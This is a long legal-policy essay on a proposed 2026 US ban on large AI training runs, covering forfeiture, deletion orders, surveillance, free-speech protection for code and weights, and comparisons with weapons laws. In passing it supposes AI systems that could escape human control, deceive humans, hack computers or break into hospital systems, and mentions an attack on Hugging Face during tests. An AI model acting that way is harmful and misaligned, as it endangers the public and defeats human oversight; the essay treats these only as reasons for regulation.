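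Forfeiture allows the government to take property connected with a crime without paying for it. The 2026 bill provides for forfeiture of assets and intellectual property. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), a woman lost her share of a car because her husband, without her knowledge, had used it for sex with a prostitute. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not entitle her to compensation. Congress has since given innocent owners a defence in most federal civil forfeiture cases, so a cloud provider that knew nothing of the start-up's illegal training run could probably keep its chips.

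If the start-up owned the chips, forfeiture would cost it about $310 million for a run 7 per cent over the cap. It could rely on *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), in which a traveller had failed to declare $357,144 in cash that he was lawfully taking abroad. The Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate to the offence and therefore an unconstitutional excessive fine. A company that had deliberately trained a forbidden model for months would have a much weaker argument.

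### Copying or destroying a model

Officials may demand a copy of a model long before they want to destroy it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require developers to disclose material such as code, training data and weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's trade secrets as property and said the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. An AI company would have a similar claim if officials promised secrecy and then passed its weights to a rival.

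An order to switch a model off is less drastic than an order to delete it, because the company can restart the model if it wins an appeal. The 2026 bill would let officials order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a separate bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm".

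A company that had to delete a demonstrably dangerous model would probably get no compensation. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court did not require Virginia to pay for red cedars it had ordered people to cut down because the trees carried a disease that threatened nearby apple orchards. The company would have a better case if a falling cap made its model illegal without any evidence of danger. It would have lost the model's entire value, and it would have had especially good reason to expect to keep the model if officials had approved the training.

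American regulators already require companies to delete models as a remedy for misconduct. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company accused of deceiving users about facial recognition, to delete models it had developed with their pictures. But that was a settlement, and it did not establish that Congress could order the deletion of every model of a certain size.

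A company would normally be entitled to a hearing before such an order took effect, except in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed a city to seize and destroy food it believed was rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Officials could use the same argument against a model that was breaking into hospital computer systems. But if the only copy were on a disk in a locked room, they could wait for the hearing.

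### European rules

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. Any interference must have a legal basis and be necessary for a legitimate aim, such as public safety or preventing crime. The European Court of Human Rights has extended this protection to business premises, though it gives governments more freedom to interfere there than in homes. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the court found a violation when competition inspectors took documents from construction companies' offices without a judge's approval.

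In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights allowed tax officials to demand a copy of all the data on a server shared by several companies. The companies could complain to a higher authority, and officials had to return or destroy irrelevant material after the review. A European AI inspectorate would need similar safeguards if it copied a cloud provider's server.

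Article 1 of the Convention's first Protocol protects possessions. A state that takes them must usually pay an amount reasonably related to their value, but it has more freedom to control how owners use them. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the Court accepted the destruction of a publisher's books after British courts found them obscene. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it paid owners for their guns but did not pay dealers for lost future business, and the Court later rejected a dealer's complaint about this. Chip owners might likewise be paid for their chips, but not for the profits they had hoped to make by training models.

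### Would a lasting ban lead to mass surveillance?

Critics argue that as training gets cheaper, a lasting ban would require the government to watch more and more people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the dilemma in detail in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

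Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a source of electricity. Even if almost everyone refrained, a few people would not, and the police usually act only after a crime. He doubts that either halting the dangerous research or changing people's motives would be enough. The remaining options are policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt and, for dangers that arise between states, stronger global government.

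In Nick Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. Bostrom does not recommend building this system now, and he warns that a tyrant could abuse it. But he argues that if there were a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, people who refused such surveillance might have to accept that destruction.

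Supporters of a compute cap can reply that a high cap needs nothing like this. At 10^25 operations, inspectors could concentrate on large clusters and ignore home computers. But the reply depends on how long dangerous training remains expensive. Suppose the ban is meant to prevent models as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations today, which takes 2,900 H100s 100 days. The table uses the range of efficiency estimates given earlier to show when fewer chips could do the same in 100 days:

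| Improvement per year | 290 chips (one room) | 8 chips (one server) | 1 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 10 years | 13.6 years |
| 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 5.7 years | 7.7 years |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |

Better chips would shorten these times. At the middle rate, the reply would remain valid for about two years, until the training run could fit in one room. After about six years, inspectors would have to consider private homes.

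Inspectors could keep to large sites for longer if a dangerous model needs far more computation than the cap allows. If training one would take 10^28 operations today, efficiency would have to improve a thousandfold before anyone could do it within a cap of 10^25. That would take about 6.7 years at the middle estimate of how fast efficiency improves, 11.8 at the slowest and 4.1 at the fastest. Until then, the cap could stay at that level. But nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would need.

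Once officials had to lower the cap, enforcement would move from warehouses, where *See* allows routine inspections, to homes, where the police need probable cause. Congress could limit this by barring officials from lowering the cap below a set level, perhaps 10^24 operations, without a new vote. This would protect most private homes from searches for illegal training, but the ban would stop working if a dangerous model could be trained with fewer operations than that.

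### Unequal enforcement

Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so officials who enforce a ban would have great power over each of them. *Bern notice*, a Blaze Media opinion column, warns that politics could influence a department that decides which systems may proceed. The US government's recent dealings with AI companies give this concern some support.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a framework for testing models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the process then ran for about eight weeks without published criteria or fixed timelines. During that time, an export control order shut down Anthropic's leading models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Outsiders could not check whether officials had held the two companies to the same standard,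 though neither event proves favouritism. The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models it covered.

A company would find selective prosecution hard to prove. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who alleges racial bias must show that prosecutors spared similar people of another race and that the prosecutors meant to discriminate. An AI company alleging political bias would need a similar comparison, but there are so few large developers that prosecutors could nearly always point to some difference between two cases. Biased permit decisions can be easier to expose. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants while granting them to nearly everyone else, and the Supreme Court overturned the resulting convictions.

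De Mooy recommends publishing the thresholds, as export rules have long done for encryption and computer hardware, while keeping the tests themselves classified. A criminal ban could also set deadlines for permit decisions, require written reasons and grant a right of appeal. A fixed inspection schedule would make it harder for officials to single out a company they disliked.

### Would the government exempt itself?

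Yudkowsky wanted no exception for governments or armies, but legislators often make one. Since 1986, US federal law has barred civilians, but not government agencies, from owning newly made machine guns. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Careless drafting could also create an exemption. According to Reason, the 2026 bill's central prohibition applies to any "person". American courts usually presume that this word does not include the federal government, so Congress should name federal agencies if it wants the ban to cover them. Even then, the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute other federal officials, and the president could pardon them.

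The best argument for a military exemption is that researchers may need to study dangerous models to defend against them. But if a large training run could produce a system beyond human control, doing the run in a military laboratory would not make it safer. Secrecy would also make mistakes harder for outsiders to notice, and a government that had banned all its rivals from training models could gain enormous power over its own citizens.

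According to the text on Congress.wiki, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have officials develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The government would normally have to compensate companies for nationalised laboratories, but training there could continue. A ban meant to prevent superintelligence would therefore have to cover those laboratories too, and give inspectors with security clearance the power to stop training runs and report violations to Congress.

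## Is training a model protected as speech or as science?

United States courts would probably uphold a limit on the size of training runs against a free-speech challenge, but strike down a law that made it a crime to publish better training methods. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts have applied it to computer programs since the 1990s. How far it protects neural networks is unsettled.

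A ban could affect four different acts. The company with the 400-billion-parameter model might do the first three, and its customers the fourth:

- run the training computation on its chips
- publish the training program or the finished weights
- publish a paper on how to train models more efficiently
- read the model's answers

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deals mainly with the first, although its bans on possession and deployment also affect the second and fourth. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict the third as well.

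### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s, US export rules treated encryption programs as munitions. Putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could read it there. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the program, a paper about it and a set of instructions in English. The department said he needed one for all three, and withdrew its claim over the paper only after he sued.

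In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Bernstein had written Snuffle in source code, the text that programmers write and read. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials could also delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and no court could review the result.

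The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, because most people who download it want to use it rather than read it. Even the majority said that much software is not expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. The majority's decision is no longer binding precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, then sent the case back to the trial court in 2000 after the government changed the rules again.

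In a similar dispute, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), law professor Peter Junger wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for an electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that judges should consider what the code does when deciding how much regulation to allow. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

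In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the government's side won. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on film DVDs. Film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools, and a judge ordered him to remove the program and stop knowingly linking to copies. The Second Circuit upheld the order in 2001. It agreed that programmers can communicate in code, but found that the order was aimed only at the program's ability to unlock films. The court compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

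All three cases were about distribution. Bernstein could write Snuffle and run it at home without a licence, so the judges never had to decide whether the government could stop him. They also did not consider a file of weights, which no person wrote.

### Does a training run express anything?

Developers can argue that training is a necessary step in producing speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers, though paper and ink are not themselves speech. It also said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating information counts as speech. Engineers shape a model's output by choosing which texts it learns from and which answers to reward. If Congress capped training to make chatbots less critical of the government, a court should treat the cap as censorship.

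But nobody receives a message while a model is being trained. The Second Circuit, discussing an earlier case, described what a programmer communicates to a computer as "never protected". In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, holding that the First Amendment did not apply because that conduct had no expressive element. On that reasoning, a compute cap might not raise a free-speech question.

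The copyright decision in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) gives the developers a useful comparison but little legal help. A federal judge compared training a model on books to a reader learning to write, and held that the training was fair use. Copyright owners therefore cannot use copyright law to stop such training, but the ruling does not limit Congress's power to forbid training for safety reasons.

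### A compute cap under the *O'Brien* test

If a court did think that training was partly expressive, it would probably use the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and a jury convicted him of destroying it. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever message someone might send by burning one. A law that restricts conduct and incidentally burdens expression is valid under this test if:

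1. the government has the constitutional power to pass it
2. it furthers an important or substantial interest
3. that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression
4. it restricts expression no more than is essential to that interest

Congress could pass a cap of 10^25 operations under its power over interstate commerce, since a run of that size uses chips and electricity worth many millions of dollars. Preventing a catastrophe is plainly a substantial interest, so the dispute would be over whether the government had enough evidence to show, as the Supreme Court requires, that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will reduce them. The attack on Hugging Face happened during tests, so it would be only indirect evidence for a limit on training.

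*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests that judges would give Congress considerable freedom on this point. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, then accepted the government's prediction that China might misuse Americans' data, although the app's owner disputed it. A prediction about superintelligence would be more speculative because no such system exists, but judges would be reluctant to make Congress wait until one does.

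A compute cap easily meets the third requirement because it applies equally to a chatbot, a weather model and a model that writes poetry. The bill's six traits are less neutral. Banning systems that can hack into computers regulates what a system does, much as the order against DeCSS did, but banning systems that can deceive humans comes closer to regulating the content of a system's output and would need stronger reasons.

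Later cases have relaxed the fourth requirement. The government need not choose the least restrictive law that would work, as long as its law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A cap of 10^25 operations would leave the 70-billion-parameter model legal, along with everything people write about AI. MIRI's draft would be harder to defend because it requires approval for training that uses 10^22 operations or more, which is enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A linguist training such a model to study how grammar is learned would need official permission, though nobody thinks a model of that size could escape human control.

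### When permission becomes censorship

Permits raise a separate problem, because an official who decides case by case can favour models whose output he agrees with. Bernstein won largely for this reason. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the licence he needed from a building permit, which a newspaper must also get for a new printing plant. A city could abuse building permits to punish a newspaper, but the chance arises too rarely for them to be useful for censorship.

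A permit to train looks more like the building permit if officials consider only security, the model's dangerous abilities and the number of operations used in training, and more like Bernstein's licence if they can refuse whenever training would be against "the public interest". The more a model's answers influence public debate, the more a judge would worry about that discretion.

Congress could reduce the risk by using the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system. Officials would have to decide within a short, fixed period, and an applicant who was refused could get a prompt decision from a court. Speed matters because a two-year appeal would be of little use to the start-up that planned a 19-day run. Judges disagree about whether the government must also go to court itself to justify each refusal.

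### Publishing code and weights

The program that controls a training run is ordinary source code, and researchers publish such programs to show how their methods work. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment would protect the code as speech, though the government could still regulate what the code does if it had good enough reasons.

Weights are more like object code than source code. A person who opened the file for a 70-billion-parameter model would see a huge list of numbers and could not tell from reading it whether the model wrote French or predicted protein structures. Nearly everyone who downloads weights wants to run them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the encryption cases therefore do not give developers a general right to publish weights.

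Advocates of open models can answer that an audience of specialists is enough. The Second Circuit said that experienced programmers can read even pure object code, and that the difficulty of understanding a work does not affect its protection. Some scientists study weights to learn how a network represents a fact or a word, which they cannot do from a description of the model alone. For them, publishing weights is a way to share results.

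Even if weights are speech, a ban on publishing the most dangerous ones might be valid. *Corley* is a strong precedent because the court relied on how quickly anyone could copy and use DeCSS. Weights spread just as quickly, and developers cannot recall them. A narrow law would forbid publishing models with specified dangerous abilities but let approved researchers study them under supervision. A law against publishing any weights would be hard to justify because it would also cover a student's model for recognising birds.

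### A ban on research by topic

Suppose a university researcher finds a method that cuts the computation needed for training to a quarter. The 400-billion-parameter run would fall from 3.6 × 10^25 operations to 9 × 10^24, just under the cap. Her paper could undermine the law, so the government would have a reason to stop its publication. But publishing the paper doesn't train a model, and the First Amendment protects this kind of scientific expression.

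*O'Brien* would not help the government here, because the law would single out her paper for its subject. American courts call this a content-based restriction and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the law to serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Her lawyers would point out that Congress could lower the cap or monitor more chips instead. The Ninth Circuit said in *Bernstein* that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas seemed to "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

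The government sometimes wins even under a demanding test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made it a crime to give expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even on how to resolve disputes peacefully. But the law applied only to people who worked with those groups, and the Court stressed that such people could still say what they liked independently. A similar AI law might forbid a researcher to advise a company that she knew was planning an illegal training run, but she could still publish in a journal that the company could read.

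Her experiments are harder to classify than her paper. The Supreme Court has never recognised a constitutional right to perform experiments, and safety laws restrict many of them. But those laws normally regulate a dangerous material or procedure. If she tests her method on a tiny model that is harmless in itself, the government can only be worried about what she might learn. A judge could reasonably see a ban on that test as an indirect way to suppress her idea.

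Congress can decline to fund research into efficient training, and universities that depend on federal grants would then do less of it. But a treaty would not give Congress the power to punish publication. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an international agreement could free the government from constitutional limits. If the United States joined MIRI's agreement, it would probably have to attach a reservation to the promise that nobody would teach or publish prohibited research.

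### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government won a court order that stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order delayed the article for about six months. Morland had no access to classified documents and had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wanted to show that official secrecy was preventing a proper debate about nuclear weapons.

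The government asked a court to block the article under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about weapon design even if a private citizen has worked it out independently. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He weighed the magazine's temporary loss of some freedom if he wrongly stopped it against the risk of nuclear war if he wrongly let it publish.

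The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

Supporters of a research ban can cite Warren, who reasoned much as they do that when one possible mistake is irreversible, a judge should prefer to risk the other. But his order was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and no higher court reviewed it. It also concerned the design of a weapon that everyone knew would work. Under the standard that some Supreme Court justices had set in the Pentagon Papers case eight years earlier, the government would have to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It could hardly prove that about a paper on efficient training,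 which might contribute to a dangerous model several years later, after many other people had made further discoveries.

Warren also dealt only with an order blocking publication in advance. The government might instead let the researcher publish and then prosecute her. That would avoid the special rule against prior restraint, but strict scrutiny would still apply, and the threat of 20 years in prison would deter most scientists as effectively as a court order.

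### Are a model's answers speech?

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its characters and killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue because she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the words were speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts.

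Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does, mainly because people have a right to receive and use information. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a model's answers do not express its developers' views, because developers do not choose or even know what it will say in a particular conversation. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue similarly in *Speech Certainty* (2025) that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it, and that the developers of machine-learning systems do not.

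The argument based on readers is the stronger one for ordinary chatbots. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court was protecting the people who wanted to read it, whatever rights its foreign authors had. Someone who asks a model to explain the case for and against a tax has much the same interest in the answer. If Congress banned models from criticising the president, it would be strange for a court to uphold the ban on the ground that no human had written the criticism.

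Much of what AI agents produce has no human reader, however. In an earlier case, the Second Circuit had considered Recurrence, a program that told users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers wanted customers to obey it mechanically, and the court held that its instructions were not protected when used that way. Commands that an agent sends to another company's server would have an even weaker claim to protection, because no person reads them.

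A training ban would prevent some future models from existing, but it would not forbid any particular answer. Users could still query existing models and read everything people write. They therefore have a real interest in challenging rules about what models may output, but a much weaker one in demanding that a company train a larger model.

### The right to science

International law protects science more directly than the First Amendment does. Article 15 of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It also requires governments to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research". Opponents of a ban could cite both provisions, since a ban might delay new medicines and would stop some researchers from doing their work.

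Article 4 of the treaty allows limits, but they must have a basis in law, be compatible with the nature of the right and serve only the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020 the UN committee that oversees the treaty accepted that governments may take precautions before the science is certain if an activity could cause serious and effectively irreversible harm. But it warned them not to let precaution prevent beneficial progress. A cap on the largest training runs would fit that guidance better than a ban on whole fields of research. The treaty has little force in American courts because the United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. Britain has ratified it, but British courts do not enforce it directly.

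The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has more legal force. Under Article 13, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but Article 52 permits restrictions that are set out in law, respect the essence of the freedom and are proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. If the EU adopted a training ban, its Court of Justice would therefore ask whether a milder measure, such as supervised training, could give the same protection.

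Germany's constitution also protects research, without listing any specific exceptions. The Federal Constitutional Court still upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops in 2010, including a public register of the fields where researchers grew them. The court said parliament could act as a precaution while scientists were unsure about the long-term effects. The German government could cite that decision to defend a compute cap, but the crop rules let research continue under conditions, and a permanent ban would interfere with research much more.

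### State laws on a "right to compute"

Some American states have considered laws that would make a ban harder to adopt locally. Montana's governor signed the first, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), in April of that year. The Act covers government actions that restrict people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" and that infringe their rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", a test close to strict scrutiny. The definition of computational resources includes hardware, algorithms and machine learning, so it would cover a cluster of H100s.

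If a Montana city forbade training runs above 10^24 operations, a company could challenge the rule, and the city would have to show that it needed the limit and that no less restrictive measure would protect the public. This would be very difficult, since a run in the next state would be just as dangerous. A rule against noise from the company's data centre would be easier to defend, because the Act lists preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest.

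Because the Act protects computing "for lawful purposes", Montana could make large training runs a crime and then argue that the Act no longer covered them. A court might reject this argument, since it would let the state avoid the Act's test by passing a ban. But the Act is an ordinary statute, and a later legislature could repeal it or write an exception into a new law. The legislature also declared that the right to compute is part of the state constitution's protection of property and expression. If Montana's courts agreed, the right would survive a repeal of the Act.

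Supporters present these laws as shifting the burden of justification to the government. *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), an article from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who says the government should have to justify its restrictions. The article also describes Montana's law as requiring companies to create a shutdown mechanism, but that requirement was in an earlier draft. The enacted version only requires those who use AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

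Critics see right-to-compute laws as a way to stop towns from regulating data centres. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* counts five such measures in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Most are based on a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. Leslie Zellers, a lawyer with the Local Solutions Support Center, told the news outlet Prism that a state legislature cannot know enough about every community to make such decisions for it, according to Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block*.

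These bills had made slow progress by the summer of 2026. New Hampshire's did not become law and was sent for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Legislators there also proposed an amendment to the state constitution, which would be much harder for a later legislature to undo. An Ohio committee approved an amended bill in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but in August the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page still showed no vote by the full House. South Carolina's bill went to a committee the day it was introduced in January, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

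None of these measures could block a valid federal ban, because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law superior to state laws and constitutions. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid patients in California to use home-grown cannabis, although state law allowed it, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. Training a frontier model has a far more obvious effect on interstate commerce. Montana's Act applies only to state and local government, and it expressly does not override federal laws.

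Montana's Act would give no defence to a company prosecuted under a federal ban, though the company could still argue that the ban violated the First Amendment. Under *Printz v. United States* (1997), Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme, so Montana could make enforcement less convenient by telling its police not to help federal agents find the chips used for illegal training runs.

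## How does a ban compare with the laws on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons?

American and British laws already punish people for making certain weapons, even if nobody uses them. The sponsors of the 2026 bill compare its 20-year maximum sentence with the penalties for nuclear weapons. But the American minimum for making a nuclear weapon is 25 years, and such a weapon has no civilian use. A better comparison for a large training run is a nuclear reactor, which is useful but needs a licence.

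### What the weapons laws forbid

Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, or to make, possess, transfer or use one. Authorised government work is exempt, but a private company cannot apply for permission. A company can, however, get a licence to own and run a nuclear reactor, and commits a crime if it willfully does so without one.

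The laws on biological and chemical weapons must allow ordinary science and industry, since hospitals keep dangerous bacteria and factories use chlorine. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* forbids developing or keeping a biological agent "for use as a weapon", meaning for any purpose that is not protective, preventive, scientific or otherwise peaceful. A lesser offence covers possessing a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, so prosecutors can convict someone who keeps a large stock of anthrax without proving what he planned to do with it. The chemical law uses a similar test. According to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends a lawful use and the type and quantity fit that use.

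The law on smallpox is stricter and bars anyone from knowingly making or possessing the virus, even for research, except under the authority of the US health secretary. Congress gave its reason in 2004, in text recorded in the US Code: a private person or company has "no legitimate reason" to hold the virus or an atomic weapon without explicit government permission.

Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 exempts peaceful purposes and sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 bans developing, possessing or using chemical weapons, and making military preparations to use them. The government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* describes a licensing system for the chemicals under the tightest international controls. The Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998 made it a crime to knowingly cause a nuclear explosion. It did not cover building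 a bomb, which Parliament made a crime in 2001.

| Law | Forbidden act | Mental element | What is exempt | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, atomic weapons (42 U.S.C. 2122, 2272(b)) | Developing, making, possessing or using one | Knowledge | Authorised government work | 25 years to life |
| US, reactors and similar facilities (42 U.S.C. 2131, 2272(a)) | Making, owning or running one without a licence | Willfulness | Licensed work | Up to 10 years; up to life with intent to harm the US or help a foreign state |
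| US, foreign weapons programmes (18 U.S.C. 832(a)) | Helping the programme of a "foreign terrorist power" | Willful participation or knowing support | None stated | Up to 20 years |
| US, biological weapons (18 U.S.C. 175) | Developing or keeping an agent as a weapon | Knowledge | Peaceful purposes, including research | Up to life; up to 10 years for unjustified possession |
| US, smallpox virus (18 U.S.C. 175c) | Making or possessing it | Knowledge | Work authorised by the health secretary | 25 years to life |
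| US, chemical weapons (18 U.S.C. 229, 229A) | Developing, possessing or using one | Knowledge | Peaceful purposes; officials holding weapons for destruction | Any term; death or life if someone dies |
| UK, biological weapons (1974) | Developing or keeping an agent without a peaceful purpose | None stated, except for transfers | Peaceful purposes | Up to life |
| UK, chemical weapons (1996) | Developing, possessing or using one | Intended purpose; a defence for people who neither knew nor suspected | Permitted purposes | Up to life |
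| UK, nuclear explosions (1998) | Causing one | Knowledge | Armed conflict | Up to life |
| 2026 AI bill | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a forbidden system | Recklessness | Chartered work, once the pause ends | Up to 20 years |

The AI bill has a lower maximum penalty than most of these laws, but it would convict people who knew less. The head of the company with the 100-billion-parameter model, who ignored his engineers' warning about the parameter count, could be guilty under the bill. He might not be if Congress copied the word "knowingly" from the weapons laws.

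British law can be harsher on managers. When a company commits an offence under the 1974 Act, a director is also guilty if the offence was "attributable to any negligence" on his part, and the maximum sentence is still life. Under that rule, the start-up's chief executive, who approved the extra chips without asking what they were for, could go to prison for a long time.

The weapons laws provide civil remedies as well as prison terms. American officials can ask a judge to seize a biological agent, or seize and destroy it without a warrant in an emergency. They can also get an injunction against someone who is only preparing to make one. In both cases, the owner can object by showing that the purpose is peaceful. According to the U.S. Code, officials can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation of the chemical weapons law, and need only show that the violation probably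 happened. An AI law could likewise let officials stop a training run in progress with an injunction and decide later whether to seek a prison sentence.

### Is 20 years "similar" to the nuclear penalties?

In their summary, Sanders and Casar call the bill's maximum "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", but they name no statute. The obvious one is the law against making atomic weapons. In an official copy of the U.S. Code from March 2026, its penalty is 25 years to life in prison, with a fine of up to $2 million. The minimum rises to 30 years for someone who also uses the weapon or threatens to, and the sentence is life if anyone dies. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties, so a person who tried to build a bomb and failed would face a minimum sentence five years longer than the bill's maximum.

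The sponsors may have had another law in mind. The U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022) sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for helping the nuclear programme of a foreign terrorist power. That term means a designated terrorist group or a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. CustomsMobile's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats*, a copy checked in January 2026, has the same wording. But this offence covers helping a particular enemy, and prosecutors could often charge the same person with participating in the development of an atomic weapon, which carries the longer sentence. The section that sets the 20-year maximum also punishes making a radiological weapon, a device that spreads radioactive material, with up to life in prison.

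Other nuclear offences also have a 20-year maximum sentence. One covers theft and dangerous handling of nuclear material when nobody dies. Another covers various breaches of the atomic energy law intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The sponsors' phrase is defensible if "related to" includes such offences, but it would mislead readers who think it means the penalty for making a bomb.

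The 25-year minimum sentence for making an atomic weapon dates only from 2004. Before then, a person who made one without hostile intent faced at most ten years, and until 1969 at most five. Those are still long sentences for people who might have harmed nobody, but they show that Congress did not always think such a long minimum was necessary to prevent private nuclear weapons. The difficulty of obtaining the material probably prevented more of these weapons than the threat of prison did.

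The ten-year maximum still applies to running a reactor without a licence. A company that trained a useful model above the cap without permission would be committing an offence closer to that than to building a bomb, so on this comparison the bill's maximum sentence is twice as high. If its managers meant the model to attack the United States, the reactor law would support a longer sentence, because it allows life imprisonment for hostile intent.

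### Uranium, viruses and weights

Nuclear weapons need materials that are rare and hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, plans on the assumption that a country might need about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, for a first bomb. Enrichment plants are expensive and usually large, and inspectors can weigh what goes in and out.

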